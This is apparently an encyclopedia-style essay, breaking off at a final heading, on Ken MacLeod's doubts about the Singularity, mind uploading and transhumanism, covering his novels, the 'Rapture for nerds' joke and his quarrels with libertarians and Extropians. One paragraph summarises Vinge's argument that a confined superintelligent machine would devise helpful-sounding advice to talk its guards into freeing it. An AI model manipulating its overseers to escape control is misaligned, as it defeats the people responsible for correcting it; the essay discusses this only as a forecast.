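# Ken MacLeod's scepticism about the Singularity and transhumanism

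## Who is Ken MacLeod, and what are the hopes he doubts?

Ken MacLeod (born 1954) is a Scottish science fiction writer. In his first four novels, the Fall Revolution series (1995 to 1999), people copy their minds into computers, outlive their bodies and sometimes become something that no longer counts as human. Some of his readers sincerely hoped for such a future. MacLeod mostly did not, and he has explained why in interviews, essays and talks since the 1990s.

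The hopes include the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Mind uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer to run there. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of body and mind. A posthuman is a being, descended or copied from humans, that no longer has ordinary human limits.

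### Life and politics

MacLeod spent his first ten years on the Isle of Lewis, where his father was a minister of the Free Presbyterian Church, a small, strict Calvinist denomination. The family then moved to Greenock, an industrial town west of Glasgow. He argued with his parents about evolution, which they rejected. When The Herald asked him in 2016 whether his interest in utopias went back to this upbringing, he saw some truth in that. The church had taught him an "intense emphasis on ideas and getting your ideas right", which had encouraged him to think about the big picture. He also remembered it as dogmatic, narrow and afraid of dangerous ideas. This background matters because he came to think of the Singularity, "the Rapture for nerds", as a religious hope expressed in technical terms.

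MacLeod graduated in zoology from Glasgow in 1976 and went on to research biomechanics at Brunel University. There he joined the International Marxist Group, a Trotskyist organisation. In a memoir for The Herald, he recalled living on pork pies, Mars bars and cola while occupying the university's administration block in protest at higher fees for foreign students. Disappointed by Trotskyism, he joined the Communist Party in the mid-1980s, "at exactly the wrong time", and left in 1990 or 1991. Meanwhile, after a series of clerical and temporary jobs, he retrained in information technology and worked as a computer programmer until 1997, when he became a full-time writer. His school friend Iain Banks, by then a successful novelist, had tired of hearing about the books MacLeod was going to write and gave him a cast-off Amstrad computer to write one on.

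While he wrote it, the Soviet bloc was collapsing and he was reading the critics of socialism. Many of them were libertarians, who hold that markets and voluntary agreements should replace most or all of the state. In *Science fiction and politics*, an early 2007 interview published by Velcro City Tourist Board, he said the mild form of libertarianism is that of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. He described the extreme form, anarcho-capitalism, as "Thatcherism – on drugs!" It would leave even law and defence to private firms.

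One of the critics' arguments stayed with him. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises held that without private property nobody exchanges goods, without exchange there are no prices, and without prices nobody can tell a worthwhile project from a wasteful one. MacLeod also took seriously Marx's theory of history, in which technology outruns law and custom until society breaks down or advances to a higher stage. He noticed that Mises and Marx could both be right, and he expressed this worry in his introduction to the American edition of *The Star Fraction* (2008): "What if capitalism is unstable, and socialism is impossible?"

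MacLeod's description of his own politics has changed over time. In 2007 he accepted the label "hard-left libertarian", meaning a hard line on guns, drugs and free speech together with tax-funded public services. By the time of Penny Red's *Full interview with Ken MacLeod* (2010), he no longer defined himself as a socialist. In *Response*, a reply to a group of critics, MacLeod (2015) described what he supported in practice as "very moderate social democracy", since nothing more exciting looked feasible. American libertarians have nonetheless given him three Prometheus Awards.

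### The argument for a Singularity

The best-known statement comes from Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer. He begins by claiming that technology will soon produce something more intelligent than a human being, by one of four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, links between people and machines so close that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge extended that trend and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is four years from now.

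Designing intelligent machines takes intelligence, so a superhuman intelligence could build a better one, which could then build an even better one in less time. Vinge took this idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who called it an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Vinge illustrated the size of the change by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt to a problem about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run through the possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that ran such simulations at much higher speed would leave humans as far behind as humans had left the animals.

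From this he concluded that nobody living before the event can predict what comes after it, because the models people use to forecast stop working at that point and "a new reality rules". The Singularity takes its name from this conclusion. He thought science fiction writers had been the first to feel this limit, because they had once set their wildest inventions a million years ahead and now their careful extrapolations reached the unknowable within decades.

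Vinge also argued that nobody could prevent the Singularity. Every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought confining the machine would fail too, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people guarding it would experience years in which to devise helpful-sounding advice that would set it free.

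He did allow that the Singularity might never happen. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against machine minds, and they might be right. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought hardware equal to the brain was ten to forty years away. But some suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the computers of the day fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off before machines reached the human level. Most of the argument therefore depends on its first claim, that machines or augmented humans will pass that level. If they never do, no runaway follows, and the steps about speed, unpredictability and competition don't apply.

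Vinge had fears as well as hopes about the Singularity. He described the possible outcomes for ordinary humans as "pretty bad" and listed extinction among them. Others looked forward to the event with fewer reservations.

### Uploading, transhumanism and the Extropians

*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes how uploading would work. Someone scans a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by cutting it into thin slices and photographing each under a microscope, or by having tiny robots take it apart. From the scan, a computer reconstructs the network of neurons and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer then runs the result. If this works, a mind with the original's memories and personality exists as software and can live in a robot body or a simulated world.

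Both of those scanning methods destroy the brain, which leaves open whether the original person survives. A sceptic can say that the patient died and that a program with the patient's memories is now running somewhere else. A believer replies that memory and personality made the patient who they were, and that both are still there. Many transhumanists expect that an upload would be conscious and that the person would have survived, but Bostrom reports that they disagree among themselves. They also disagree about the Singularity, and some think a sudden break is unlikely.

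Bostrom, a philosopher, writes as an insider who helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He wanted it to span the political spectrum, which transhumanism had not always done. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957 for the idea that humanity could transcend itself, but its modern sense comes from Max More, a British emigrant to California. More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. Their followers, the Extropians, met at conferences and especially on an email list, where many people first came across transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s. More's principles included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order". The last is a libertarian term for order that arises among free individuals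 without a planner, and More later replaced it with "open society".

MacLeod told Winter (2014), in *Turbulent Years Ahead*, that he modelled the posthumans in his third novel on real Extropians, "some of whom" had been blatant about wanting godlike power and caring nothing for the rest of humanity. Bostrom remembers other Extropians on the email list as thoughtful.

### The Fall Revolution novels

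*The Star Fraction* (1995) is set in the 2040s, in a Britain broken into tiny rival states and watched over by the United States and the United Nations. *The Stone Canal* (1996) follows two students from 1970s Glasgow, the libertarian Jonathan Wilde and the communist David Reid, to New Mars, an anarcho-capitalist colony many light-years away through a wormhole. *The Cassini Division* (1998) reveals that the wormhole was built by the Outwarders, humans who had left for the outer Solar System, uploaded themselves and begun to think thousands of times faster than a human brain can. They took Jupiter's moon Ganymede apart and, as Kara.Reviews' *The Cassini Division* recounts, used copies of other people's minds as forced labour. They then settled on Jupiter, and computer viruses sent from there shut down nearly every computer on Earth and helped to wreck civilisation.

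The Solar Union, the society that grew out of the wreckage, is socialist and has neither money nor a state in the usual sense. It fears the Outwarders partly because of that history and partly because beings so much faster and cleverer might see no reason to keep humans around, and might want the matter humans are made of. The Cassini Division, the Union's front-line force, destroys whatever rises from Jupiter's atmosphere. It relies on mechanical computers because the enemy can infect electronic ones. Russ Allbery, in *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod* (2023), knew of no other novel in which unmodified humans fight a runaway Singularity to a standstill. *The Sky Road* (1999) starts from the same world but describes an alternative future, in which greens and "barbarians" have inherited the Earth and a quieter society is building a spaceship.

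### Character, plot and author

Readers can easily mistake MacLeod's opinions when they look for them in these books. He gave Wilde roughly his own date of birth and his own student years, working from diaries he had kept at Glasgow. But he gave Reid, the communist, his experience of stumbling on Mises's argument in the 1970s. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *MacLeod, Ken* calls the novels venues for debate rather than preaching. Jo Walton wrote for Reactor that "the text doesn't take a position."

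Ellen May Ngwethu, who narrates MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* and wants the posthumans dead, lives by a philosophy that her society calls the True Knowledge. It holds that rights rest on power and interest: "Life is aggression, and successful life is successful aggression." When asked why more powerful beings should be worse than humans, Ellen answers that good means good for us. Her colleague Mary-Lou Smith asks who "us" is. Smith says humans and posthumans are all machines with minds in a mindless universe, and that they form an "us" wherever they can work together. Shalizi (2015), in *Some Paths to the True Knowledge*, thinks Ellen's argument is much the weaker one, unless she really can destroy her enemies. MacLeod wrote both speeches, so anyone who quotes Ellen's as his own creed needs a reason for passing over Smith's.

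The plot of a novel is hardly a safer guide to its author's views. When the 2007 interviewer asked MacLeod for his main objection to the Singularity, he protested that "in that novel the Singularity happens!" He said he had no objection to the concept in principle, but was suspicious about how hard it is to build a machine as intelligent as a human and about why the idea had become popular. A story about life after the Singularity has to let it happen, however likely its author thinks it is. The moral of the plot is just as hard to determine. The Kara.Reviews critic complained that Ellen turns out to be right about everything, whereas Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, could not say whether she was humanity's saviour, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both.

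MacLeod's own view is surprisingly close to Ellen's on one point. In Locus' *Ken MacLeod* (2000), he disagreed with someone who had called her the most evil protagonist in the universe, and added, "Ellen's belief is mine". He meant that human beings are their own moral arbiters and that there is no good beyond what is good for them. He argued that morality comes down to sympathy and solidarity, which depend on shared emotional capacities, and he saw no reason why these should extend beyond the species. He concluded that humans owe nothing to non-human entities of any kind. In 2010 he still thought that everything has to be judged by human interest, though his target then was green politics. In 2014 he applied the principle to the Outwarders. He said that if such beings ever existed, humanity should "do unto them before they do unto us", and he called the word "genocide" unhelpful for describing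 this.

It is harder to say how much further the agreement goes. Allbery guessed that the True Knowledge was not MacLeod's own philosophy, which is about half right. In his 2015 reply, MacLeod traced it to egoists he read in 1997, writers who deny that anyone has duties beyond self-interest. Among them was Dora Marsden, an early twentieth-century feminist editor. He had argued a version of it under his own name in a small egoist journal, where he wrote that a realistic socialism rests "not on morals but on might". But he had wanted a tough-minded defence of ordinary social democracy, and he noted that Ellen had taken the doctrine in a different direction.

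His statement of 2000 also leaves Smith's question open. If morality depends on shared emotional capacities, it matters a great deal whether a mind copied from a human brain still has them. The premise that sympathy ends at the species boundary does not settle whether such a copy counts as human.

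## Why does he compare the Singularity with religious salvation?

A character in *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Some Protestants believe that at the Rapture, Christ will take the faithful up alive to meet him and leave everybody else behind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes the line to sum up what people usually expect of the event, "a kind of Transcendence stripped of mysticism". The joke works because most people who look forward to the Singularity consider themselves thoroughly secular.

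In the online discussion *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), a reader named Jef Poskanzer remembered the speaker as Ellen, mocking the Outwarders. That is plausible, since Ellen narrates the book and wants the Outwarders dead. MacLeod's *The downloadable boy*, the excerpt from the novel that Salon printed in 1999, does not contain the phrase but includes a quarrel that could serve as a commentary on it. Ellen dreams that she is drinking hash beer in an abandoned space station in 2062 with a fat, spotty boy of about nineteen. He wants to rebuild the universe as matter that thinks and live inside it as a program, while she wants a universe full of people having a good time.

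### How the phrase spread

By September 1999 Shalizi was using "the Rapture for nerds" as another name for the Singularity. The phrase soon became "the rapture of the nerds", which the Canadian science fiction writer Cory Doctorow quoted with approval in a column for Locus (2007). Doctorow saw the Singularity as an apocalypse for believers in progress, mirroring the one expected by people who think the world has been getting worse since the Fall. It arrives when there is "so much progress that we run out of progress", and it ends the human race "in rapture and joy". In *The 21st century*, a list of questions and answers about the future, the British writer Charles Stross begins his reply on the Singularity with "Forget it" and then calls it the rapture of the nerds.

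Doctorow and Stross then used the phrase as the title of a comic novel, published in 2012. Its hero, Huw Jones, is a Welsh potter and technophobe. His parents have gone up to "the cloud", a civilisation of uploaded minds housed in the remains of dismantled moons and planets, and Huw eventually has to plead before a galactic court for the people who stayed behind in their bodies. Reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books in *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, Pawel Frelik called MacLeod's phrase "clearly dismissive and ironic" and thought the title repeated it in the same sense. In the 2012 discussion, though, Doctorow described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt", and said parts of the Singularity story excited him as much as they did its promoters. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", and said that if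 everyone went up to "AI heaven" tomorrow he would find it "kind of cool".

Frelik, like many others, credits MacLeod with the first use of the phrase, but MacLeod himself seems to have disclaimed it. Stross reported in 2012 that MacLeod says he got it from somewhere else, though Stross could not remember where.

### What the two hopes have in common

The Rapture and the Singularity both come suddenly and divide history in two. Believers in the Rapture expect it without warning, and Vinge thought nobody living before the Singularity could foresee what came after it. His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) comes especially close to the religious picture. *The Technological Singularity*, a master's thesis by Stephens (2015), recounts how a handful of the novel's characters wake from suspended animation some fifty million years in the future and find that the rest of humanity has vanished. One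 character refuses to call this an extinction, arguing that the vanished people had become so intelligent that those left behind could no longer understand their goals.

As in religious salvation, only some people go. In Ellen's dream the boy dismisses the ten billion people on Earth as "doomed". When Ellen says she doesn't like to see people suffer, he tells her that she won't have to, because once she is a program she can "just edit them out".

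Those who go receive new bodies. Christians expect one that no longer sickens or decays, while the boy, who regards the human body as "a spacesuit for a fish", expects to be whatever he likes instead of what chance and his genes have made him. He is thinking of modelling his next body on Ellen's.

Finally, the chosen escape death, which is the claim Ellen attacks hardest. She says that peeling a brain away layer by layer and modelling it on a computer is "what I call dying". The boy answers, "It's transcending," and slaps his chest to show her what dying really is. Then Ellen sees her parents on a screen, their bodies twitching while pipes suck out their brains. They smile and tell her, "See you in ten thousand years." A Christian family might part at a deathbed with much the same hope of meeting again.

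MacLeod would have known this kind of hope from childhood, though probably not the Rapture, which is mainly an American evangelical doctrine. The Free Presbyterians hold to the Westminster Confession of 1646, which teaches that there will be one general resurrection and judgement at the last day, and that people still alive then will not die but be changed.

The comparison is weakest on morals. In the Calvinism of MacLeod's upbringing, God chooses who will be saved and nobody can earn a place, whereas the boy has chosen himself and needs only the equipment. He has no judge to face and no duty to the people he leaves, while a Christian waiting for the Rapture should still love their neighbours. Ellen complains largely that the boy's salvation requires nothing of him.

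### Does the resemblance count against the forecast?

MacLeod told Locus in October 2000 that if religious belief in immortality disappeared, "a kind of scientific belief in immortality or very long life" would take its place. He called this ironic, because hardly anyone in history would then have had to face a finite life with nothing after it. He said the people who did might be "a little blip", and perhaps "just us".

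The remark is relevant to both the Singularity and uploading, though MacLeod named neither. He presented the scientific hope as a successor to the religious one, which is also the point of the joke. But he added that what replaces religion was "possibly even a reality", so he evidently did not think a belief must be false just because it replaces a religious one.

The steps below reconstruct an argument from the joke, this remark, and what MacLeod said in 2007 about distrusting the reasons for the idea's popularity. He has not put the argument in this form.

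1. The Singularity, as its hopeful followers picture it, offers what the Rapture offers: a sudden change, a place among the chosen, a new body and no death.
2. People want these things badly, and would want them whether or not any machine could ever supply them.
3. People who want something badly tend to believe in it on thin evidence.
4. Therefore the popularity of the Singularity is poor evidence that it will happen.
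5. Therefore it probably will not happen.

The first four steps are reasonably coherent, but the fifth does not follow from them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a cautious person gives the Singularity a 10% chance before asking what anyone else believes. Of a thousand forecasts with that chance, 100 come true and 900 fail. Suppose also that the promise is so attractive that 60% of such forecasts win a devoted following, whether or not they are true. Then 60 true forecasts and 540 false ones have followers. The true ones are still 10% of those with followers, so learning that people believe in the Singularity gives the cautious person no reason to change the estimate.

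Bayes's theorem gives the general rule for how evidence should change a probability. If S stands for the Singularity and B for widespread belief in it, then P(S | B) = P(S) whenever P(B | S) = P(B | not S). Belief would count slightly in favour of the Singularity if the believers had some insight. If 90% of true forecasts and 60% of false ones attracted a following, the chance would rise from 10% to 90 out of 630, or about 14%. Belief would count against the Singularity only if it were less common where the forecast is true. If only 30% of true forecasts attracted a following, the chance would fall to 30 out of 570, or about 5%. Anyone who wants to reach step 5 needs a reason to think that true forecasts attract belief less often than false ones. The resemblance to religion is not such a reason, since religious writings also promised sight to the blind, and surgeons later learned to restore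 it by removing cataracts.

Wishes may still distort the details of a forecast, above all its date. One contributor to the 2012 discussion passed on a remark by Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, that prophets of utopia always expect it to arrive within their own lifetimes. This charge is more useful than a general resemblance to religion because anyone can check it against the record. Not every forecast fits the pattern. Stephens reports that the American historian Henry Adams, writing in the early twentieth century, extrapolated the acceleration of technology to a date of 2025, when he would have been 187. Adams was a gloomy man, though, so he isn't a clear counterexample to a remark about utopians.

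The first step also needs a restriction. Vinge's argument from hardware and self-improving machines does not imply that anyone will gain a new body or an endless life, and he listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. He also did not appeal to the number of people who agreed with him, so step 4 does not weaken his argument. The promises of salvation come from uploading and from the assumption that the machines will be friendly. The jibe therefore applies to the boy in the space station but largely not to Vinge. A critic could reply that religions have always included an apocalypse for the damned as well, and that dread can distort judgement as much as hope does. But if hope and fear are equally suspect, the resemblance to religion no longer favours either forecast, and the only thing left to examine is how the machines would work.

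### What believers and scholars answer

Believers tend to respond to that point. A pseudonymous enthusiast, Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, called the Singularity "the opposite of religion", arguing that religion has faith in supernatural powers that work miracles, while the Singularity rests on "confidence in the powers of humans". The distinction is real, because a forecast about computers depends on chips, brain scans and programs, all of which can fail publicly, while nobody can inspect how the Rapture is supposed to work. But the reply concerns the means of salvation, and the joke was about the wish for it. People can also have more confidence in human powers than the evidence supports.

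Stephens thinks this has happened with Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the idea famous. Kurzweil starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He admits that this trend has to end, because transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms. But he treats it as one episode in a much larger acceleration that includes all computing, all technology and finally biological evolution. Stephens objects that Kurzweil picks the milestones himself, and has more freedom in placing them the further back they lie. A law that broad is very hard to refute. Stephens says such prophets announce a redemptive future "with the assuredness of the religiously devout".

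The likeness also has historical roots. Stephens cites the scholar Eric Steinhart, who traces much transhumanist thought to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who tried to join evolution to Christianity. Teilhard favoured genetic engineering and foresaw a worldwide communications network. He expected intelligence to converge on an "Omega Point" that he identified more or less with the mind of God. Apart from God, his vision contains much of the modern idea of the Singularity.

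Scholars of religion have studied how the hope spreads as well as where it came from. *There and Back Again*, an article in the journal *Implicit Religion*, finds that science fiction turned against uploading and technological immortality in the 1980s and returned to advocating "transhumanist salvation" in the twenty-first century. Its examples are novels by Stross and Doctorow, the two writers who made the nerds' Rapture into a comedy. The article argues that vivid stories make uploading seem normal and so encourage people to believe in it. A story can have this effect whatever the novelist thinks of uploading.

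### Marxism and the kingdom on earth

MacLeod's comparison invites the retort that Marxism also resembles a religion. Critics have long described it as a secular form of eschatology, religious teaching about the end of history, with the working class as the chosen people, the crisis of capitalism as the last catastrophe, and the classless society as the kingdom of peace. Stephens says the Singularity mirrors classical Marxism in moving history towards a final utopia. He names Hegel, from whom Marx took the idea that history has a direction, as the Singularity's clearest ancestor. Transhumanism also has more direct links to the left. An account on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) traces many transhumanist themes to the British scientific left between the wars. In 1929 the Marxist scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people improving on life step by step until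 humanity became "completely etherealized" and consciousness perhaps vanished.

In *The Cassini Division*, MacLeod also gives religious traits to the socialists who despise the Outwarders' heaven. "On this rock we had built our church," Ellen says of the True Knowledge, in a passage collected in Goodreads' *The Cassini Division Quotes*, and she credits it with replacing "piety with immortality". In the opening chapter, reprinted in MacLeod's *Divisions* (2009), Ellen looks about twenty but is more than ten times that age, so anyone who mocks the Outwarders for wanting to live for ever must mock her side too. She quotes a mock scripture, the Books of Jordan, by chapter and verse. At a party, Jonathan Wilde teases her comrades for making a martyred prophet of a man he remembers seeing on television.

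In his 2015 reply to critics, MacLeod did not address the charge against Marxism, but his comments suggest how he might answer it. The critic Farah Mendlesohn had found in his novels a romance with Perfectionism, a Puritan belief that people can gradually grow into grace and create a kingdom on earth. She contrasted this with Calvinism. MacLeod replied that in his Presbyterian childhood he had heard of Perfectionism only as an oddity of the Methodists, and that the idea that good works can improve the world and build a kingdom on earth was "entirely mainstream Calvinism". He wrote that once revolution no longer seems appealing or likely, the romance in his books is "with improvement, with reform, with meliorism". Meliorism is the belief that effort can gradually make the world better. He described the heroines of this romance as stubborn church ladies who keep toiling when they are tired,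 and he counted an old Communist among them.

MacLeod does not disown the religious ancestry of his politics. He once told Mendlesohn, with admitted hyperbole, that "All the churches in Britain started as parties in the Revolution!" In June 2004, dismayed that an American president was claiming powers MacLeod thought the English Revolution had abolished, he went to look at a local copy of the Scottish National Covenant of 1638. He found its rant against the Roman Antichrist alien, but its phrases about the people's liberties and the security of their homes and livings revived him. He could discard the Covenant's theology and keep its political claim, and a fair critic would have to let transhumanists treat their own religious ancestry the same way.

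Stross drew a similar distinction in November 2012, after the transhumanist Anders Sandberg had sent the Extropians' email list a link to an essay by MacLeod. In Stross (2012), *An old skeleton tumbles out of the list closet*, he credited Marxism with a serious attempt to analyse human behaviour and blamed its failure on the ideology and system of control that others built on it. An analysis can be sound even if its followers treat it like a religion. Mises's argument about prices, which troubled MacLeod most about socialism, is an objection to how planning works and would be just as strong if Marxism did not resemble a religion.

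Most of the comparison with the Rapture does not apply to gradual reform, which needs no sudden break or chosen few and does not abolish death. Yet MacLeod still hoped that humanity would reach space. He ended the 2015 reply by conceding that the transformation of society might take longer than some had expected, and quoted a Hegelian Marxist's joke that "The Absolute is not in a hurry". Neither was he, he wrote, "but I still think we'll make it to the ships". He gave no argument for expecting this, and a transhumanist could fairly call it faith, though MacLeod did not promise that it would happen before he died.

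## What did he say to the libertarians and transhumanists who read him?

Many libertarians and transhumanists shared MacLeod's hope of reaching space, and some became early fans of his novels. The Libertarian Futurist Society, an American group, gave its Prometheus Award to *The Star Fraction* in 1996, to *The Stone Canal* in 1998 and to *Learning the World*, his 2005 novel of first contact, in 2006. Nine of his other books have been finalists. He argued with such readers for years, mostly in good humour, but he eventually spoke harshly about the Extropians.

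### What drew them

David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) describes an anarcho-capitalist society in which people subscribe to a protection agency much as they buy insurance. If customers of two agencies have a dispute, the agencies take it to an arbitrator they agreed on in advance, since fighting would cost more. Murray Rothbard argued for a similar system on the principle that nobody may use force against a peaceful person, which he thought ruled out taxes. Robert Nozick thought one agency would come to dominate its territory and become, in effect, a minimal state.

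MacLeod said in his 2015 reply to critics that these three writers were his source for the institutions of two fictional societies: Norlonto, a stateless enclave in north London in *The Star Fraction*, and Ship City on New Mars. He said he had mixed these institutions with his own labour, "with enough and as good left over". This is a joke about John Locke's theory that people come to own unclaimed things by working on them, provided they leave enough for everybody else. Nozick had based his own theory of property on Locke's.

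MacLeod also wrote jokes for the other side. A protection company in *The Star Fraction* is called the Felix Dzerzhinsky Workers' Defence Collective, after the founder of the Soviet secret police. Jesse Walker quoted the name in *Anarchies, States, and Utopias*, an article and interview for the American libertarian magazine Reason. He suggested that libertarians and socialists both liked the series because neither noticed the jokes meant for the other.

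Uploading raised a problem that particularly interested libertarians. Michael Grossberg, who founded the society behind the award, explains the appeal of *The Stone Canal* in an appreciation, *Identity, anarchy, robots with rights and space colonization*, citing its independent robots with individual rights and the question of who owns what when more than one copy of a personality is running. Libertarian theory often starts from the claim that people own themselves, which assumes that each body has one self. Self-ownership alone does not settle whether a copy of Jonathan Wilde that wakes up in a cloned body is a joint owner of Wilde's estate, a new person with nothing, or the property of whoever paid for the body.

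The Extropians noticed the awards too. When *The Sky Road* became a finalist in 2001, the Australian writer Damien Broderick joked on their email list that it was "refreshingly ecumenical" of libertarians to honour novels with Trotskyist heroes. Sandberg (2001) replied that the prizes were well deserved.

### What he told the libertarians

Asked about his sympathies in a telephone interview in August 2000, MacLeod told Walker, "I think definitely more libertarian than socialist," though he later became less sympathetic to both. He had seen no new evidence that an economy without markets could work, and he found the nineteenth-century critics of socialism "astonishingly prescient". But he did not think socialism was finished, because the problems that gave rise to it remained.

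The most urgent of these was war. Libertarians, he said, have a glib argument that war is the business of the state and so has nothing to do with capitalism. He called this nonsense, since "even a minimal state is going to make trouble". An anarcho-capitalist could agree and conclude that there should be no state at all, but a stateless society still has neighbours with armies. A firm would find it hard to charge for defence against them, because defending a territory protects those who don't pay as well as those who do. Friedman himself called national defence "the hard problem".

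MacLeod's other complaint was that poverty and economic crises persist. He told Reason that many people were "just libertarians because the stock market is going up" and would change their views in a depression. This was soon tested, as American technology shares had peaked five months earlier, but the results were mixed. The crash of 2008 was followed by Occupy Wall Street, but also by the Tea Party, which wanted less government. Even if MacLeod was right about why people believe in markets, that wouldn't show that they are wrong to.

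He made such arguments in person as well as in print. According to a profile reproduced on the Writer Interviews blog, he posted most often to a science fiction newsgroup, then to one about Trotsky, and slightly less often to talk.politics.libertarianism. Charles Stross told the Extropians in September 2001 that MacLeod sometimes went drinking with the local libertarians, "where they bicker good-naturedly about politics".

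MacLeod came to his most original argument against them through another kind of individualist, the mathematician Svein Olav Nyberg. In 1997 both men worked at Edinburgh University, and Nyberg, who had enjoyed the novels, got in touch. Nyberg then advocated the egoism of Max Stirner, a nineteenth-century German philosopher who regarded duties and rights as "spooks", ideas that people invent and then obey. Through Nyberg's online journal, *non serviam*, MacLeod discovered the English egoist Sid Parker, and through Parker the earlier writer Dora Marsden.

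MacLeod then wrote for the journal himself, arguing that anarchists who claim to follow their own interests are still obeying a moral scruple, because they refuse to use the state even when it would serve them. Partly under the influence of libertarian argument, he wrote, millions of people had "allowed their interests to be sacrificed to 'the free market'". He compared them to a starving man who will not steal because he believes it is immoral. An egoist might agree that stealing is immoral but would ask why that mattered.

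MacLeod drew on Robert Heinlein's novel *Starship Troopers* to suggest what these people should do instead. In the novel, a teacher tells his class that to vote is to use force. If the teacher is right, MacLeod argued, people with little property still have a weapon in the vote. An egoist among them should use it to get whatever the state can provide, and encourage others to do the same.

This is a good reply to a libertarian who appeals to self-interest, but not to one who believes in rights, since that person never agreed that only interests count. It also gives an egoist little reason to vote. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a strict egoist would stay at home and enjoy whatever the other voters won. The argument needs people to act out of loyalty to one another, which egoism does not require.

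MacLeod remembered pacing the quay at South Queensferry, near Edinburgh, as the piece came together, and said the True Knowledge "was born right there". He meant it to support moderate social democracy and, beyond that, a move towards something like the "feasible socialism" of the economist Alec Nove, who wanted public enterprises, cooperatives and small private firms to trade in markets. Shalizi had nearly guessed this in his review of the novel. MacLeod's newsgroup posts made him doubt that MacLeod believed the True Knowledge, and he placed MacLeod's serious socialist ideas near Nove's.

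Readers still disagree about his politics. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls him "avowedly socialist", while Quillette's *The Libertarian History of Science Fiction* (2020) counts him among "libertarian-leaning authors", of a flexible, classical liberal sort. Each label fits some of what he said around 2000, but neither describes his position in 2015 well.

### How the Extropians read *The Cassini Division*

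In October 2000 the economist Robin Hanson read *The Cassini Division* and wrote about it to the Extropians' list. "People like us are clearly the bad guys in the book," he wrote in *MacLeod's Cassini Division* (Hanson 2000), and he decided that their main crime was selfishness. As he read it, MacLeod accepted that uploading, wormholes and anarcho-capitalism would work, but thought selfish people would spoil them. Once powerful, these people would grab so much that everybody else would unite to kill them.

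Hanson thought the stereotype had some basis. People on the list did strike outsiders as more selfish than average, and ordinary people seemed to deeply fear letting such people have power. But he denied that this mattered, because "selfish techie nerds are and will remain largely powerless". A few nerds with a secret invention have almost never steered history, he argued, because organisations large enough to have power depend on coalitions of people with many different values.

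That prediction looks less safe now. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) describes a small group of libertarian-minded billionaires who lead the main AI companies, and lists Extropianism among the sources of the industry's outlook. Several of these men admire the novels of MacLeod's friend Iain Banks, a socialist whose utopia, the Culture, is run by benevolent machines. Hanson could still answer that the companies need investors, customers and governments, which is what he meant by a coalition. But his claim that the nerds' own values "won't matter much" is harder to defend when so few of them make the decisions.

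Other members of the list thought Hanson had read the novel too simply. Broderick, quoted in Hanson's reply, said that MacLeod tried different responses to posthumans from book to book, and that the Outwarders were "a kind of botched first pass". Andrew Lias (2000) had heard that MacLeod recognised only one intentional moral in the book: posthumans should finish upgrading themselves before they turn aggressive. This was surely a joke, but Hanson wanted to know what it could mean.

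Damien Sullivan (2000) thought Hanson's summary was simplistic but his conclusion was basically right. He wrote that the Outwarders started the war while they were still human, and that, like many people on the list, they had bragged about the coming extinction of humanity and the dismantling of the planets, including Earth. He also pointed out that the Solar Union owed its existence to a socialist artificial intelligence that was friendly to humans. MacLeod had made much the same point to Reason that summer, saying that the irony of the novel, which few readers had spotted, was that "it's a war of one artificial intelligence against its rivals".

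MacLeod does not appear to have joined in, but he later confirmed Hanson's suspicion by telling Winter that he had modelled the Outwarders on real Extropians. Sullivan's post supports what MacLeod said about some members' indifference to humanity, since it was written by someone on the list and sent to the people it described.

The members did not always enjoy the attention. In 2012 MacLeod published an essay on socialism and transhumanism in the magazine Aeon. In a message that Stross quoted in reply, Sandberg wrote that he had known an old thread on the list "would come back and bite us". He was embarrassed by what one member had said there, but he still found the essay interesting, and asked whether people could have a common human identity without basing it on religious fictions.

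Some people close to transhumanism were happy to be associated with him. The Lifeboat Foundation, which works on threats to human survival and draws many of its advisers from transhumanist circles, includes him on its advisory board. Its page, *Ken MacLeod, M.Phil*, describes him as a techno-utopian socialist who differs from most techno-utopians over strong AI, meaning a machine that has a mind and understands. According to the page, he doubts that anyone can build such a machine, and doubts even more that anyone should. The page doesn't mention any advice he has given, so the listing is stronger evidence that the foundation tolerates his views than that he sympathises with the foundation's.

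### Should humans strike first?

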